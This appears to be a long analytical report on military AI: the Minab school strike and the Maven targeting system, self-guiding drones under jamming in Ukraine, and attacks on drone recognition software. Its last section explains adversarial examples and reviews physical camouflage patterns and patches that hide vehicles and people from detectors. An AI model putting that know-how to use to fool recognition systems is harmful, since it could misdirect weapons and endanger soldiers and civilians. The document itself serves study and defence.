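Early counts of the dead were higher than later ones. On 11 March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026), an article in The Intercept, gave a toll of at least 175, while Iranian state media reported 168. Minab's prosecutor, Ebrahim Taheri, put the toll at 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Airwars spent months checking identities, and its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives 157 named dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or under.

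Bloomberg's figures, more than 150 dead and at least 123 of them children, fit that list. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission attributed at least 178 civilian deaths to two American strikes on 28 February. The mission placed 22 of those deaths in the town of Lamerd, which leaves 156 for Minab.

All these counts pass the threshold of hundreds. O'Connor (2026), in the Newsweek analysis *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, ranks the strike among the deadliest American attacks on civilians since the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

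### What Maven did

By 2026, besides marking trucks in video, Maven Smart System combined more than 150 data inputs into one picture for commanders. It could also suggest targets and help staff rank them and match them with munitions, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, an article on the news site Semafor. Intelligence analysts, lawyers, commanders and launch crews still had their own steps in the kill chain. Maven was used between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews.

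Staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets, which includes judging how each one serves the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The time saved adds up when staff revise lists repeatedly in the last days before a war. Whether this made the strikes safer depends on whether staff used the time to check targets or to add more.

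Fusing the inputs could not correct the Minab entry unless one of them contained the correction, and the analyst's note was in a tool outside the targeting database. A commander whose screen drew on 150 inputs might well have trusted the label more than the old record behind it justified.

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, the officials told Bloomberg, although it is not clear why. This resembles automation bias, except that these staff apparently took the absence of a warning to mean that a target had been checked. Maven seems to have had no such check at the time, because Palantir added functions after the strike that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. Two people familiar with the company's Pentagon contracts said that users' understanding of such tools often comes to differ from what the contracts provide.

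Maven also included Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, and reports differ on what it did:

- Albergotti writes that it scanned and summarised relevant documents.
- Military Times writes that it ranked targets by strategic importance with some autonomy and drafted legal justifications for strikes.
- The Decoder goes furthest, saying that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

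A summary could omit a doubt recorded in the original document, a ranking could move a doubtful site up the list, and a fluent legal draft could make a weak case look settled. But none of the three articles describes what Claude did with the Minab site, or names an official who explains its work. The figure of 1,000 is also close to the number of targets the whole campaign hit that day, so it may include the output of the entire system, not only the language model's.

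### The missing civilian-harm review

After a mistaken drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon built up teams to reduce civilian deaths. Such teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess who is likely to be there and develop less dangerous ways to strike it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them, cutting staff across several units by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one.

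No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. The decision may have mattered more, since even a full team cannot help if planners do not consult it. Team size also mattered, because ten people working ten-hour days could have spent an hour on each of 1,000 targets in ten days, while one person would have needed a hundred.

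These reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. The officials said it was unclear whether one would have raised questions about the school. However, a map of the civilian surroundings should include a school with a website and a painted playground. Larry Lewis, the civilian-harm expert who also commented on the Barisha attack, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features in their AI tools that prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

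### Human error or software

Albergotti reported on 18 March that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed humans. They said the compound had probably been on a list that Central Command compiled over decades, and that intelligence staff had missed the school or failed to record it. They added that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center and has no inside knowledge of the strike, took a similar view, telling Military Times that the missile almost certainly went to the coordinates it was given.

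They are right about the origin of the error. Nobody has reported that software mislabelled the school, and the analyst's note went astray years before Maven became central to American planning. But Albergotti's article appeared months before officials from the inquiry described staff relying too much on Maven. Both accounts can be true if people supplied the wrong entry and Maven helped turn it into a target for the first day.

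Palantir says that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the statement may be accurate. Software can work as designed and still contribute to a disaster, as the Patriot software did when it followed its criteria and classified a British Tornado as a missile.

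David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, also said in October 2026 that a human had decided on the strike, "helped by AI with targeting", according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*. NDTV presents his account as different from Bloomberg's, but the officials who spoke to Bloomberg also described people making the decisions. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing reported so far proves AI chose to attack the school on its own. Human approval establishes who is responsible for the strike, but not how much the software influenced the decision.

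A bolder claim is that more AI would have saved the school. Albergotti argues that software could have compared satellite images over time or searched the internet. Some targeting experts cited by The Decoder think an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. A person familiar with Palantir's work told Bloomberg that functions added after the strike had already caught some anomalies.

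A rough calculation supports the experts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are wrong, and an automatic check catches eight of them but also flags 5% of the sound ones. Staff would then have about 58 files to review instead of 1,000, so they could examine each one carefully.

The argument is a good reason to build such a check, but it does not rule out fault in the software that Central Command was using in February. A check can also fail. In 2021 an Air Force general said that an experimental targeting AI had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. In the example above, two wrong targets would pass unflagged, and staff who already assumed that Maven looked for stale data would probably trust those two even more. Lewis warned that if AI simply copies current military tasks, it can speed up errors caused by unchallenged assumptions.

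### How far AI's role can be shown

Much of the evidence about AI's role comes from people who did not give their names.

| Claim | Who made it | On the record? |
|---|---|---|
| The site had become a school years earlier | Satellite images and the school's own website | Yes |
| Central Command used AI tools in the war | Admiral Brad Cooper, its commander | Yes |
| AI helped with the targeting at Minab | Petraeus, who qualified it with "I believe" | Yes, but he had no reported role in the strike or the inquiry |
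| Maven's recommendations for the first day included the site | People involved in the inquiry | No |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag stale data | Officials involved in the inquiry | No |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Officials involved in the inquiry | No |
| There is no evidence that the software was at fault | A Palantir spokesperson | Yes, as a company statement |

Cooper has said publicly that AI was used in the campaign. Only unnamed officials have said that this site passed through Maven, but it probably did, because the system supported almost all the American strikes.

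The evidence that AI contributed comes entirely from those officials. They say Maven's output put the site forward as a target for the first day. If so, the software contributed to the strike. Their account deserves some weight because they were directly involved in the inquiry and Palantir's denial does not contradict it. Logs showing what Maven recommended, and what staff did next, could confirm it. Until the Pentagon publishes such evidence, AI's contribution is probable but not established.

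The wrong label was almost certainly decisive, because military experts told Albergotti that staff would have removed the site from the list if they had identified it as a school. AI is much less likely to have been decisive, because without Maven, planners would still have wanted to hit the Guard's naval sites and would have worked from the same label. Minab therefore differs from the imagined case of the clinic that was number three hundred on a list, which planners would have reached only with fast software.

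The case that Maven played a decisive role is that staff working more slowly without it might have drawn up a shorter list for the first day, or looked longer at each site. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to confirm that targets are legitimate, and that mistakes will follow. At Minab, though, the deadline came from the administration, and Maven made it easier to meet.

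### The UN mission's findings

The UN fact-finding mission, a panel of independent experts, published its report on 17 September 2026. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the experts found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by attacking the school indiscriminately. They considered the school clearly identifiable as civilian and found no evidence of military use. In their view, American forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly, which is worse than negligence.

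The report is not legally binding, and the Trump administration rejected it. A White House spokesperson attacked the record of the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. The mission had written to Washington three times without a reply, according to Shalev.

The experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, ruling out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the neighbouring base. The deaths can still count as a military AI accident, because planners apparently meant to destroy a Guard facility, not to kill children. This holds even if they were reckless, since people can take a known risk without wanting the result. In Gaza, commanders reportedly measured an error rate and accepted it. Reports on Minab describe only general warnings about old intelligence, but commanders who ignored those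 warnings had reason to expect that some targets would be wrong.

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg stressed an outdated label, but the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both could be true if the intelligence concerned the Guard's compound and planners thought the school was part of it. If that intelligence was the main reason for the strike, however, Maven's recommendation mattered less, and the failure involved recent intelligence as well as an old database.

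### The unreleased Pentagon report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Neither the United States nor Israel had publicly claimed the strike by 7 March, when Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war crimes investigation. An Israeli military spokesperson told the group that he was not aware of any Israeli strikes in the area. On 11 March, Turse reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found an American "targeting error".

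The full investigation also began in March, under a general from outside Central Command. The Jerusalem Post reports that he submitted findings in April, but an official said investigators needed more time to examine mistakes going back years. On 19 May, Cooper acknowledged that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump said on 14 July that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

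In July CNN also reported that Central Command had not ordered the broader intelligence review that normally follows a major strike. One source said the review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a Defense Intelligence Agency assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and the agency's director lost his job. Central Command also restricted access to the investigators' interviews, which might have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran. Any lesson about relying on Maven may therefore have reached its users late or not at all.

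Officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, advisers to Hegseth told some Pentagon staff that they intended to hold it until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. They had not made a final decision on timing. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing and there were no updates.

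Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the delay "disgraceful". The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. That deadline would have little effect while the Pentagon describes the investigation as unfinished. The Senate's draft also includes a provision aimed at releasing the report. On 26 November, more than three weeks after the elections, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

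## Jamming and self-guiding drones in Ukraine

At Minab, the software was used in headquarters, and people fired the missiles at coordinates they had fixed in advance. In Russia's war against Ukraine, software increasingly runs inside the weapon and steers it after the operator has lost contact. This helps both armies because jamming stops many small drones shortly before they strike, and a drone that no longer needs a radio signal can carry on. The evidence from Ukraine supports the claim that jamming forces armies towards weapons that steer themselves. It supports much less clearly the conclusion some people draw, that jamming forces armies towards weapons that choose their own targets.

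### How jamming stops a drone

The most common strike drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft with an explosive charge. The pilot steers it by watching live video from its camera, so the drone needs two radio links, one to send video and one to receive commands. Hills and buildings can block both links, especially when the drone descends to attack.

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* gives the most detailed public figures on drone jamming in Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar published it in March 2025 after dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Russian units use portable jammers to protect a valuable vehicle or position out to about 200 or 300 metres, and larger equipment with its own generators to cover much wider areas. A pilot approaching a portable jammer may therefore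 have a good picture for most of the flight and lose it in the last few seconds. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, said Ukraine's own jammers also often disrupted its drones.

Operators told Bondar that cheap FPV drones usually succeed on only 10 to 15% of missions, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. Interviewees put the rate at 70 to 80% with software that flies the drone over the last stretch, compared with 10 to 20% without it. On average, a unit therefore needs fewer than two drones per hit with the software and five to ten without it.

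These estimates come from interviews, not trials, and companies that sell guidance software had a reason to favour them. The gain is smaller for the best pilots, whose success rate would roughly double. The figures also don't isolate the effect of jamming, because the software helps with clumsy steering, moving targets and video that arrives two or three seconds late. The British institute RUSI estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month from all causes. No public count appears to separate the drones lost to jamming.

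### From steering to choosing targets

CSIS describes how terminal guidance works in the VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems in 2025. The pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows how strong the interference is. If the signal fades, the pilot can switch on a cruise mode that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has crossed the jammed zone. After finding a target by eye, the pilot locks the software on to it, and the drone makes its final approach by itself. If the link still works, the pilot can adjust the aim slightly, for example towards thinner armour.

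A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law cost $50 to $100 in 2025. When the pilot flips a switch, one algorithm follows the target and another flies the drone, while a neural network keeps updating the target's outline as the target moves.

The pilot still chooses the target but may be unable to call off the attack. According to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), The Fourth Law's current drone steers itself for the last 500 metres, which takes 18 seconds at 100 km/h. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can stop the drone if a civilian car pulls up beside the target in that time or a soldier raises his hands. Another Ukrainian company, ZIR System, told CSIS that its software can operate alone from up to 3 kilometres away, or almost two minutes at the same speed.

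Terminal guidance also works only if the pilot finds the target before the link fails. Locking on from 500 metres is enough against a jammer that reaches 300 metres, but if the jammer reaches 5 kilometres, the pilot never gets a usable picture of the target and the drone would have to find it alone. This is the main technical reason to automate target search and selection as well. Another reason is that a pilot who has to search with each drone cannot fly many at once.

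| Stage | What the software does | Human decision that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Manual flight | Carries out the pilot's commands | None, while the link holds |
| Cruise mode | Holds height, speed and direction through jamming | Whether to turn or go back while the link is down |
| Terminal guidance | Follows a target the pilot has locked on to | How to steer, and whether to break off if the link fails |
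| Recognition with confirmation | Marks possible targets on the screen | Where to look first; the pilot still chooses what to attack |
| Selection without a link | Searches an area, picks an object and attacks it | What to attack, and whether the people nearby rule it out |

In the last row, people still choose the area, the launch time and the kinds of object the software looks for. In the row above it, confirmation is a real check only if the pilot can see what the software has marked. In October 2026 Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, quoted an admiring description of AI that puts a frame around a target from a kilometre away, when "you may not even see it". A pilot who approves an attack without seeing the target is relying on the software's judgement, which can lead to automation bias.

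### What both sides use

Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024 and began buying 10,000 with AI features, about 0.5% of that number. According to the newsletter Trench Art, large-scale AI targeting began in 2025 on short-range FPV drones and in 2026 on fixed-wing drones that strike further behind the front. Soldiers' accounts support the makers' claims about terminal guidance. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex described a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank and said his unit could not have hit it without this guidance.

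NPR reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use The Fourth Law's drone. NPR's reporters watched a pilot lock one on to an old car and let go of the controls while the drone followed the car along a dirt road. This confirms that the drone can follow a target without a pilot, but the test took place in a field outside Kyiv, not in combat. Much of the public evidence for automatic target recognition comes from manufacturers. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* reports TAF Industries' claim that its new module finds and tracks targets, waits for the operator's approval and then homes in despite jamming. TAF says two brigades have tested it successfully in combat.

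Ukrainian manufacturers told RBC-Ukraine in October 2026 that a commander or operator still decides when to fire in most combat systems. The developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi described an exception, according to a June 2026 InternetUA article relaying New Scientist. He said that in an experiment near Bakhmut about two years earlier, drones lost contact on entering an area, searched it and attacked without human approval. Ukrainian forces then reportedly found destroyed vehicles and dead Russian soldiers there. Kokhanovskyi placed the test during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, but the main one around Bakhmut was in 2023, so either the date or the setting is doubtful. His account is a developer's claim about his own field, and the technology has not come into wide use.

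Russia has put basic terminal guidance on large numbers of cheap drones. Bondar (2026) writes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that all mass-produced versions of the Molniya, a fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, have a simple homing system. After the operator locks on, the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying whether it is a tank or a bus. The Molniya cost about $300 at first, and about $5,000 with better optics and a satellite link. The older Lancet costs about $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets.

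Claims by Russian manufacturers need the same caution. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, has credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such strike told Bondar that the flight path looked more like a person was steering. Another company, Kronshtadt, has promoted coordinated swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no confirmed use of them.

The strongest evidence that Russia has automated target selection comes from a drone called the V2U. Ukrainian technicians found a small Nvidia computer with image-recognition software in captured V2Us. Drones from June and July 2025 also had mobile-phone modems, so an operator could have played some part. Those captured in October and November had no modem or other external link, so Ukraine had no signal to jam. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Without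 a link, nobody could steer these drones after launch, but that doesn't show how well they chose targets or whether some flew to a place that people had selected beforehand.

### Whether jamming forces autonomy

Armies can beat jamming without making drones autonomous, most importantly by controlling each one through a fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind it. The cable carries video and commands without radio, so the pilot can see the target and call off the attack until impact. Russia introduced such drones in 2024, according to Euromaidan Press. CEPA, a Washington research institute, describes them as dominating the battlefield while commanders wait for better AI.

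Bondar notes that a fibre-optic cable adds weight to a drone, which reduces the explosives it can carry and shortens its flight, whereas onboard software preserves range and battery life. Fibre-optic drones therefore suit short attacks near the front better than strikes far behind it.

Radios that change frequency are another alternative. The American company Skydio sent Ukraine drones that used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming defeated them in 2022. The Vector, a reconnaissance drone from the German company Quantum Systems, scans for interference and switches to a clear frequency. In 2024 the V-BAT, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Shield AI, passed a test against seven powerful jammers at once. It used frequency hopping and stronger links, but also software that tracked its position without satellite signals, so the test doesn't show what better radios can achieve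 alone. Advanced radios are also easier to justify on reusable drones than on single-use explosive ones.

Relay drones pass the signal over hills and beyond the horizon, and a unit can make one from an ordinary FPV drone. CSIS found that they are not always available or reliable when the battle changes quickly. They also do little against a jammer beside the target, which can still drown out the signal at the receiving drone.

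Some long-range drones fly part of their route autonomously but rely on people for much of the final approach. Ukraine's Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, has to cross a 60-kilometre belt of jammers along the border. Jamming encouraged autonomous navigation, but people still chose the targets, and in 2025 operators steered most of the final approach manually after receiving a target plan of 15 to 20 pages. According to UNIAN, an autonomous Ukrainian ground robot that covered almost 20 kilometres in 2026 also followed a route that soldiers had scanned and chosen beforehand.

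Poor automatic recognition is another obstacle. Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. His company leaves the final strike command to an operator to protect civilians. Another developer told CEPA that trees confuse the algorithms, which can also mistake glinting puddles for vehicles.

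The trend may continue despite weak recognition. Suppose a drone that searches alone finds a target on 40% of its flights and hits it 75% of the time. It would succeed on 30% of flights, compared with the 10 to 20% that many pilots manage under jamming. An army that cares only about hits might accept such a drone, even though a person with a clear picture would choose targets better. The 30% figure leaves out what happens on the other 70% of flights, including attacks on the wrong object.

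Jamming is only one reason for automating drones. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and wants machines to replace soldiers at the front. Terminal guidance also makes training easier, since soldiers can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, calls operating under heavy jamming the key to the contest with Russia, but says the aim is effectiveness, not complete autonomy.

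Jamming gives armies a strong reason to automate the last stretch of flight. It also becomes a reason to automate the choice of target when the jamming reaches further than the pilot can lock on and the distance is too great for a fibre-optic cable. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that if Russia lets software make decisions and Ukraine refuses, Ukraine will lose, because software decides in microseconds and people take minutes, hours or days. Scharre and others made this argument about speed before the war, and it would apply even without jamming. It is strongest for shooting down incoming drones, where seconds matter and the target has no people aboard. It is weaker for a target such as a truck parked under a net, which usually allows more time for a person to decide.

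### Deaths, friendly fire and surrender

There appears to be no public count of the people self-guiding drones have killed by mistake, or of their friendly fire incidents and attacks on soldiers trying to surrender. Neither army has much reason to publish these figures. Investigators would also struggle to compile them, because video of a strike can look the same whether a pilot or software steered the drone over the last few hundred metres.

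A drone that guides itself after losing its link to the pilot could hit friendly vehicles or surrendering soldiers. Both sides use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a tank's shape often does not reveal whose it is. A pilot may know that his own unit's vehicles are on a particular road, but a drone without a link cannot receive a warning that they have moved. Soldiers have also surrendered to drones in this war. A pilot can recognise raised hands and hold back, as the law of war requires when someone clearly surrenders. Software that follows a contrasting shape cannot do this unless developers have built in a way to recognise surrender and break off the attack.

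The drones in the reported cases involving civilians were Russian. Bondar describes a Ukrainian report from May 2025 that seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked together. She interprets this as group decision-making by software. But V2Us captured over the following two months still carried modems, so an operator may have redirected the group. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) collects Ukrainian press reports of drone attacks that injured people at a market. The entry's explanations are automated assessments of those articles, not findings from an investigation.

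In the best-known case, a Russian drone killed three people in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined wreckage said that operators had sent the drone towards a particular petrol station and that its software chose the exact target on the final stretch. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded. Bondar called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system killed civilians.

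The physical evidence is incomplete. According to Meduza (2026), Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters two surviving drones from the attack, each containing an Nvidia module. The Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Drones of this type that Ukraine found earlier had a camera and a small computer but no antenna.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. That phrase could mislead, because people reportedly chose the petrol station and left the software to pick which part to hit. The drone reportedly failed at navigation, hitting neither the station nor its tanks. The deaths are also hard to call an accident, because anyone who sends an explosive drone to hit propane tanks in a city can expect to kill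 people nearby, even if these three were not the ones at risk from the intended strike.

A human pilot does not protect civilians if the pilot wants to kill them. On 22 May 2026 an operator steered a drone into a funeral procession near Sumy, killing one man and wounding nine others, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russian operator saw funeral procession in Sumy on his screen*. The day before, Ukrainian prosecutors had reported 11,000 cases of attacks on civilians with small drones. The total does not show how many involved terminal guidance, but it far exceeds the few reported attacks by drones that chose their own targets.

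### The front line and the cities

After evacuations and years of fighting, few civilians remain along much of the front, so a drone that locks on to the wrong object there will usually hit a soldier, a wrecked vehicle, a decoy or a puddle. Soldiers also move in small groups, and a V2U's warhead weighs at most 3 kilograms, so a single mistake there stays far below the threshold of tens of deaths. Some civilians do remain, and some towns lie within drone range, so a mistake could still hit civilians.

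Over a city, the same software has to classify far more civilian objects than at the front. Suppose it mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military truck. On a stretch of front with 20 vehicles, most of them military, it would almost never make this mistake. In a district with 20,000 cars, it would mistake about 20 of them for military trucks, even if no military truck were there. A drone that finds no target, or cannot get around a building, also comes down among people instead of in a field.

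Camouflage would limit autonomous targeting less in cities. Matviyuk said automatic targeting works well when targets are not hidden, and petrol stations and moving trains are not camouflaged. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* reports that a jet-powered Russian drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region in late September 2026 and killed two rail workers. A Ukrainian air force officer said Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 drones can recognise and follow objects, but that the extent of Russian AI use is hard to assess. His account does not establish whether software or a person chose the locomotive.

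Russia is moving the technology towards larger weapons. In *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), a December article from the Ukrainian news agency UNN, the American analyst Rob Lee says that Russia already uses AI-equipped Molniya drones against Zaporizhzhia and Geran drones against Kyiv. He says that automatic recognition still makes many errors, and that in 2027 Russia wants to put AI into more Gerans and into cheap cruise missiles. Gerans and cruise missiles carry far more explosive than an FPV drone, so one wrong choice of target could kill everyone in a crowded building.

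The number of drones matters as much as the size of each explosion. If an army launched 2,200 drones at cities in a month and one software fault sent 1% of them into homes or vehicles, killing two people each time, 44 people would die. Counted as one event, these strikes would pass the threshold of tens of deaths.

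## Deceiving the sensors and software of weapons

Unlike jamming, which blocks a signal, deception supplies a false one, so the weapon may keep operating and its crew may not suspect a problem. Armies have long used dummy tanks and fake radio traffic to mislead people. Deception can now also target recognition software, and a drone that has lost its radio link has no operator who might notice the trick.

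An enemy who controls what a machine perceives could in principle choose what it attacks. Senator Gallego's warning about friendly fire concerns this danger. Most of the evidence, however, is about hiding real targets, which is less dangerous.

### How a small change fools a classifier

An image classifier is a program that sorts images into categories by turning the brightness values of an image's pixels into a score for each category. If each possible image is treated as a point in a space, a decision boundary separates the images the model labels "truck" from all the others. Training sets that boundary, which can depend on textures and contrasts that people do not notice. An ordinary picture of a truck may therefore lie so close to the boundary that a small change, meaningless to a human viewer, moves it across and the model no longer labels it "truck". Researchers call the altered picture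 an adversarial example.

The standard formula treats the search for such a change as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is its true label, f is the model and δ is the change to the image. The loss, L, measures how wrong the model's answer is, and ε is a small limit on the size of the change. The formula describes the change that makes the model most wrong while staying too small to matter to a person.

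Small changes to an image can fool a model because their effects add up. Suppose a simple model multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 and adds the results. Changing every pixel by 0.01, up or down to match its weight, shifts the total by 1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift it by about 0.01. A model can therefore work well despite dust or a noisy camera and still fail when someone chooses the changes deliberately.

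On a battlefield, the enemy usually cannot edit the image inside a drone's computer and has to alter the object itself. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the formula that changes the surface of a car and searches over many camera positions. This version has no limit ε, so the pattern can be garish, but a person watching the video would still see a car with strange paint.

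### Tests on vehicles and people

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) credits Zhang and colleagues with using a simulator to develop the first camouflage pattern for hiding a vehicle from learned detectors. The first tests on real cars soon followed. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen, Chin and colleagues put printed patches on or around three cars and filmed them from about 40 and 60 metres up. The patches cut the detector's confidence that a car was present by 25% to 85%, depending on the car and the light. By then DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had started Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, a programme on defences that has since ended. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) gives the same field figures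 as the 2021 paper, so it is not independent confirmation.

*CDUPatch* (2025) describes the most realistic recent test on vehicles. Researchers put printed boards 1.2 metres square on the roofs of real cars and filmed them from drones in visible light and infrared. The cars went undetected at distances of roughly 10 to 100 metres and from every side, as long as the angle between the board and the camera stayed within about 50 or 60 degrees. The same board misled both sensors, so adding a second sensor may not prevent deception.

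The paper gives no success rate for these flights. In digital tests, the researchers added the pattern to existing drone images. It eliminated 58% to 70% of detections by the detector it was designed against, and 45% to 57% by a detector it was not designed against.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) found a much weaker effect. The team restricted its roof decals to colours its printer could produce, stuck them on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without a decal. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the altitudes in the team's simulation, the decal never hid the vehicle. The sample is too small to prove that decals fail, because the true success rate could still be as high as 13.3%, and the simulation had predicted about 12%.

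In the simulation, the decal's effect also faded quickly as the camera moved higher or tilted further from vertical. Against one model that labels each pixel, the decal succeeded in 69% of cases from 19 to 30 metres up but only 4% from 50 to 63 metres. Success fell from 29% when the camera looked almost straight down to zero when it was tilted more than 60 degrees.

Shrestha and colleagues compared each result with that of a decal of the same size without the optimised pattern. In their tests on object detectors, this plain decal accounted for between half and nine tenths of the apparent success. Studies that skip the comparison may therefore attribute to the pattern an effect that any object on the roof would have. *CDUPatch* tested boards in single colours, which hid at most 11% of cars, so its pattern probably had an effect of its own.

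Other tests report higher success rates under easier conditions. In simulation, with the camera 10 metres from a car, Liang and colleagues' pattern cut one detector's score from 90% to 2%. The scores of five detectors it was not designed against fell to between 6% and 28%. The pattern worked less well on a 1:24 model car, especially from low angles, where the uncovered tyres probably still made the car detectable. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports success rates of 66% to 73% on a 1:18 model, lower than in simulation. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports 100%, but from a small number of projected images.

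Patterns on clothing can also hide people from detection software. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that its patterns scored between 40% and 96% against eight person detectors and remained effective on a printed shirt and trousers filmed by a drone.

Deceptive patterns lose effect on models they were not designed to fool, which protects armed forces because an enemy rarely has their software. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on defending software that detects cars from above, describes attacks made without knowledge of the defended model as the most practical and attacks made with full knowledge as the hardest to resist. An enemy can gain some of that knowledge from captured drones. Ukrainian technicians who recover recognition software from a V2U, for example, could test patterns against it until Russia changes the model.

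Distance also gives drones some protection from these patterns. The Fourth Law's drone locks on to its target from 500 metres, well beyond the range at which any of the vehicle patterns worked, although a better camera might extend that range. A pattern that works only within 100 metres would have less than four seconds to disrupt a drone flying at 100 km/h. The tests that named their detectors used publicly available software, so it is unclear to what extent military models share the weakness.

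### Missed targets and wrong targets

Most of these tests measured whether a detector failed to detect a vehicle or person. Woo and Lee write that their patches aim to lower the detector's confidence, not to make it mistake a car for something else. Hiding a tank usually harms nobody else. To cause a disaster, the deceiver must make a bystander look like a target or mislead the weapon about its own location.

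Making a model report a particular wrong object is harder than hiding the right one, because the image has to end up in one chosen category. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) used infrared light, which people cannot see, to make a classifier report a traffic sign of their choice. They also built a filter that detected the attack with an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, of up to 99%. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), a printed patch made a detector label a bottle as a chair from 40 centimetres away. Both results are far from making a bus look like a missile launcher from the air.

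Ordinary camouflage may be a more likely cause of attacks on the wrong target. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) uses photographs of seven types of military vehicle under branches, nets and other coverings. The vehicles generally remained visible, but the camouflage obscured the details that distinguish similar types. The seven included the Russian T-90 and German Leopard 2 tanks, and a drone in Ukraine that confused the two could attack its own side.

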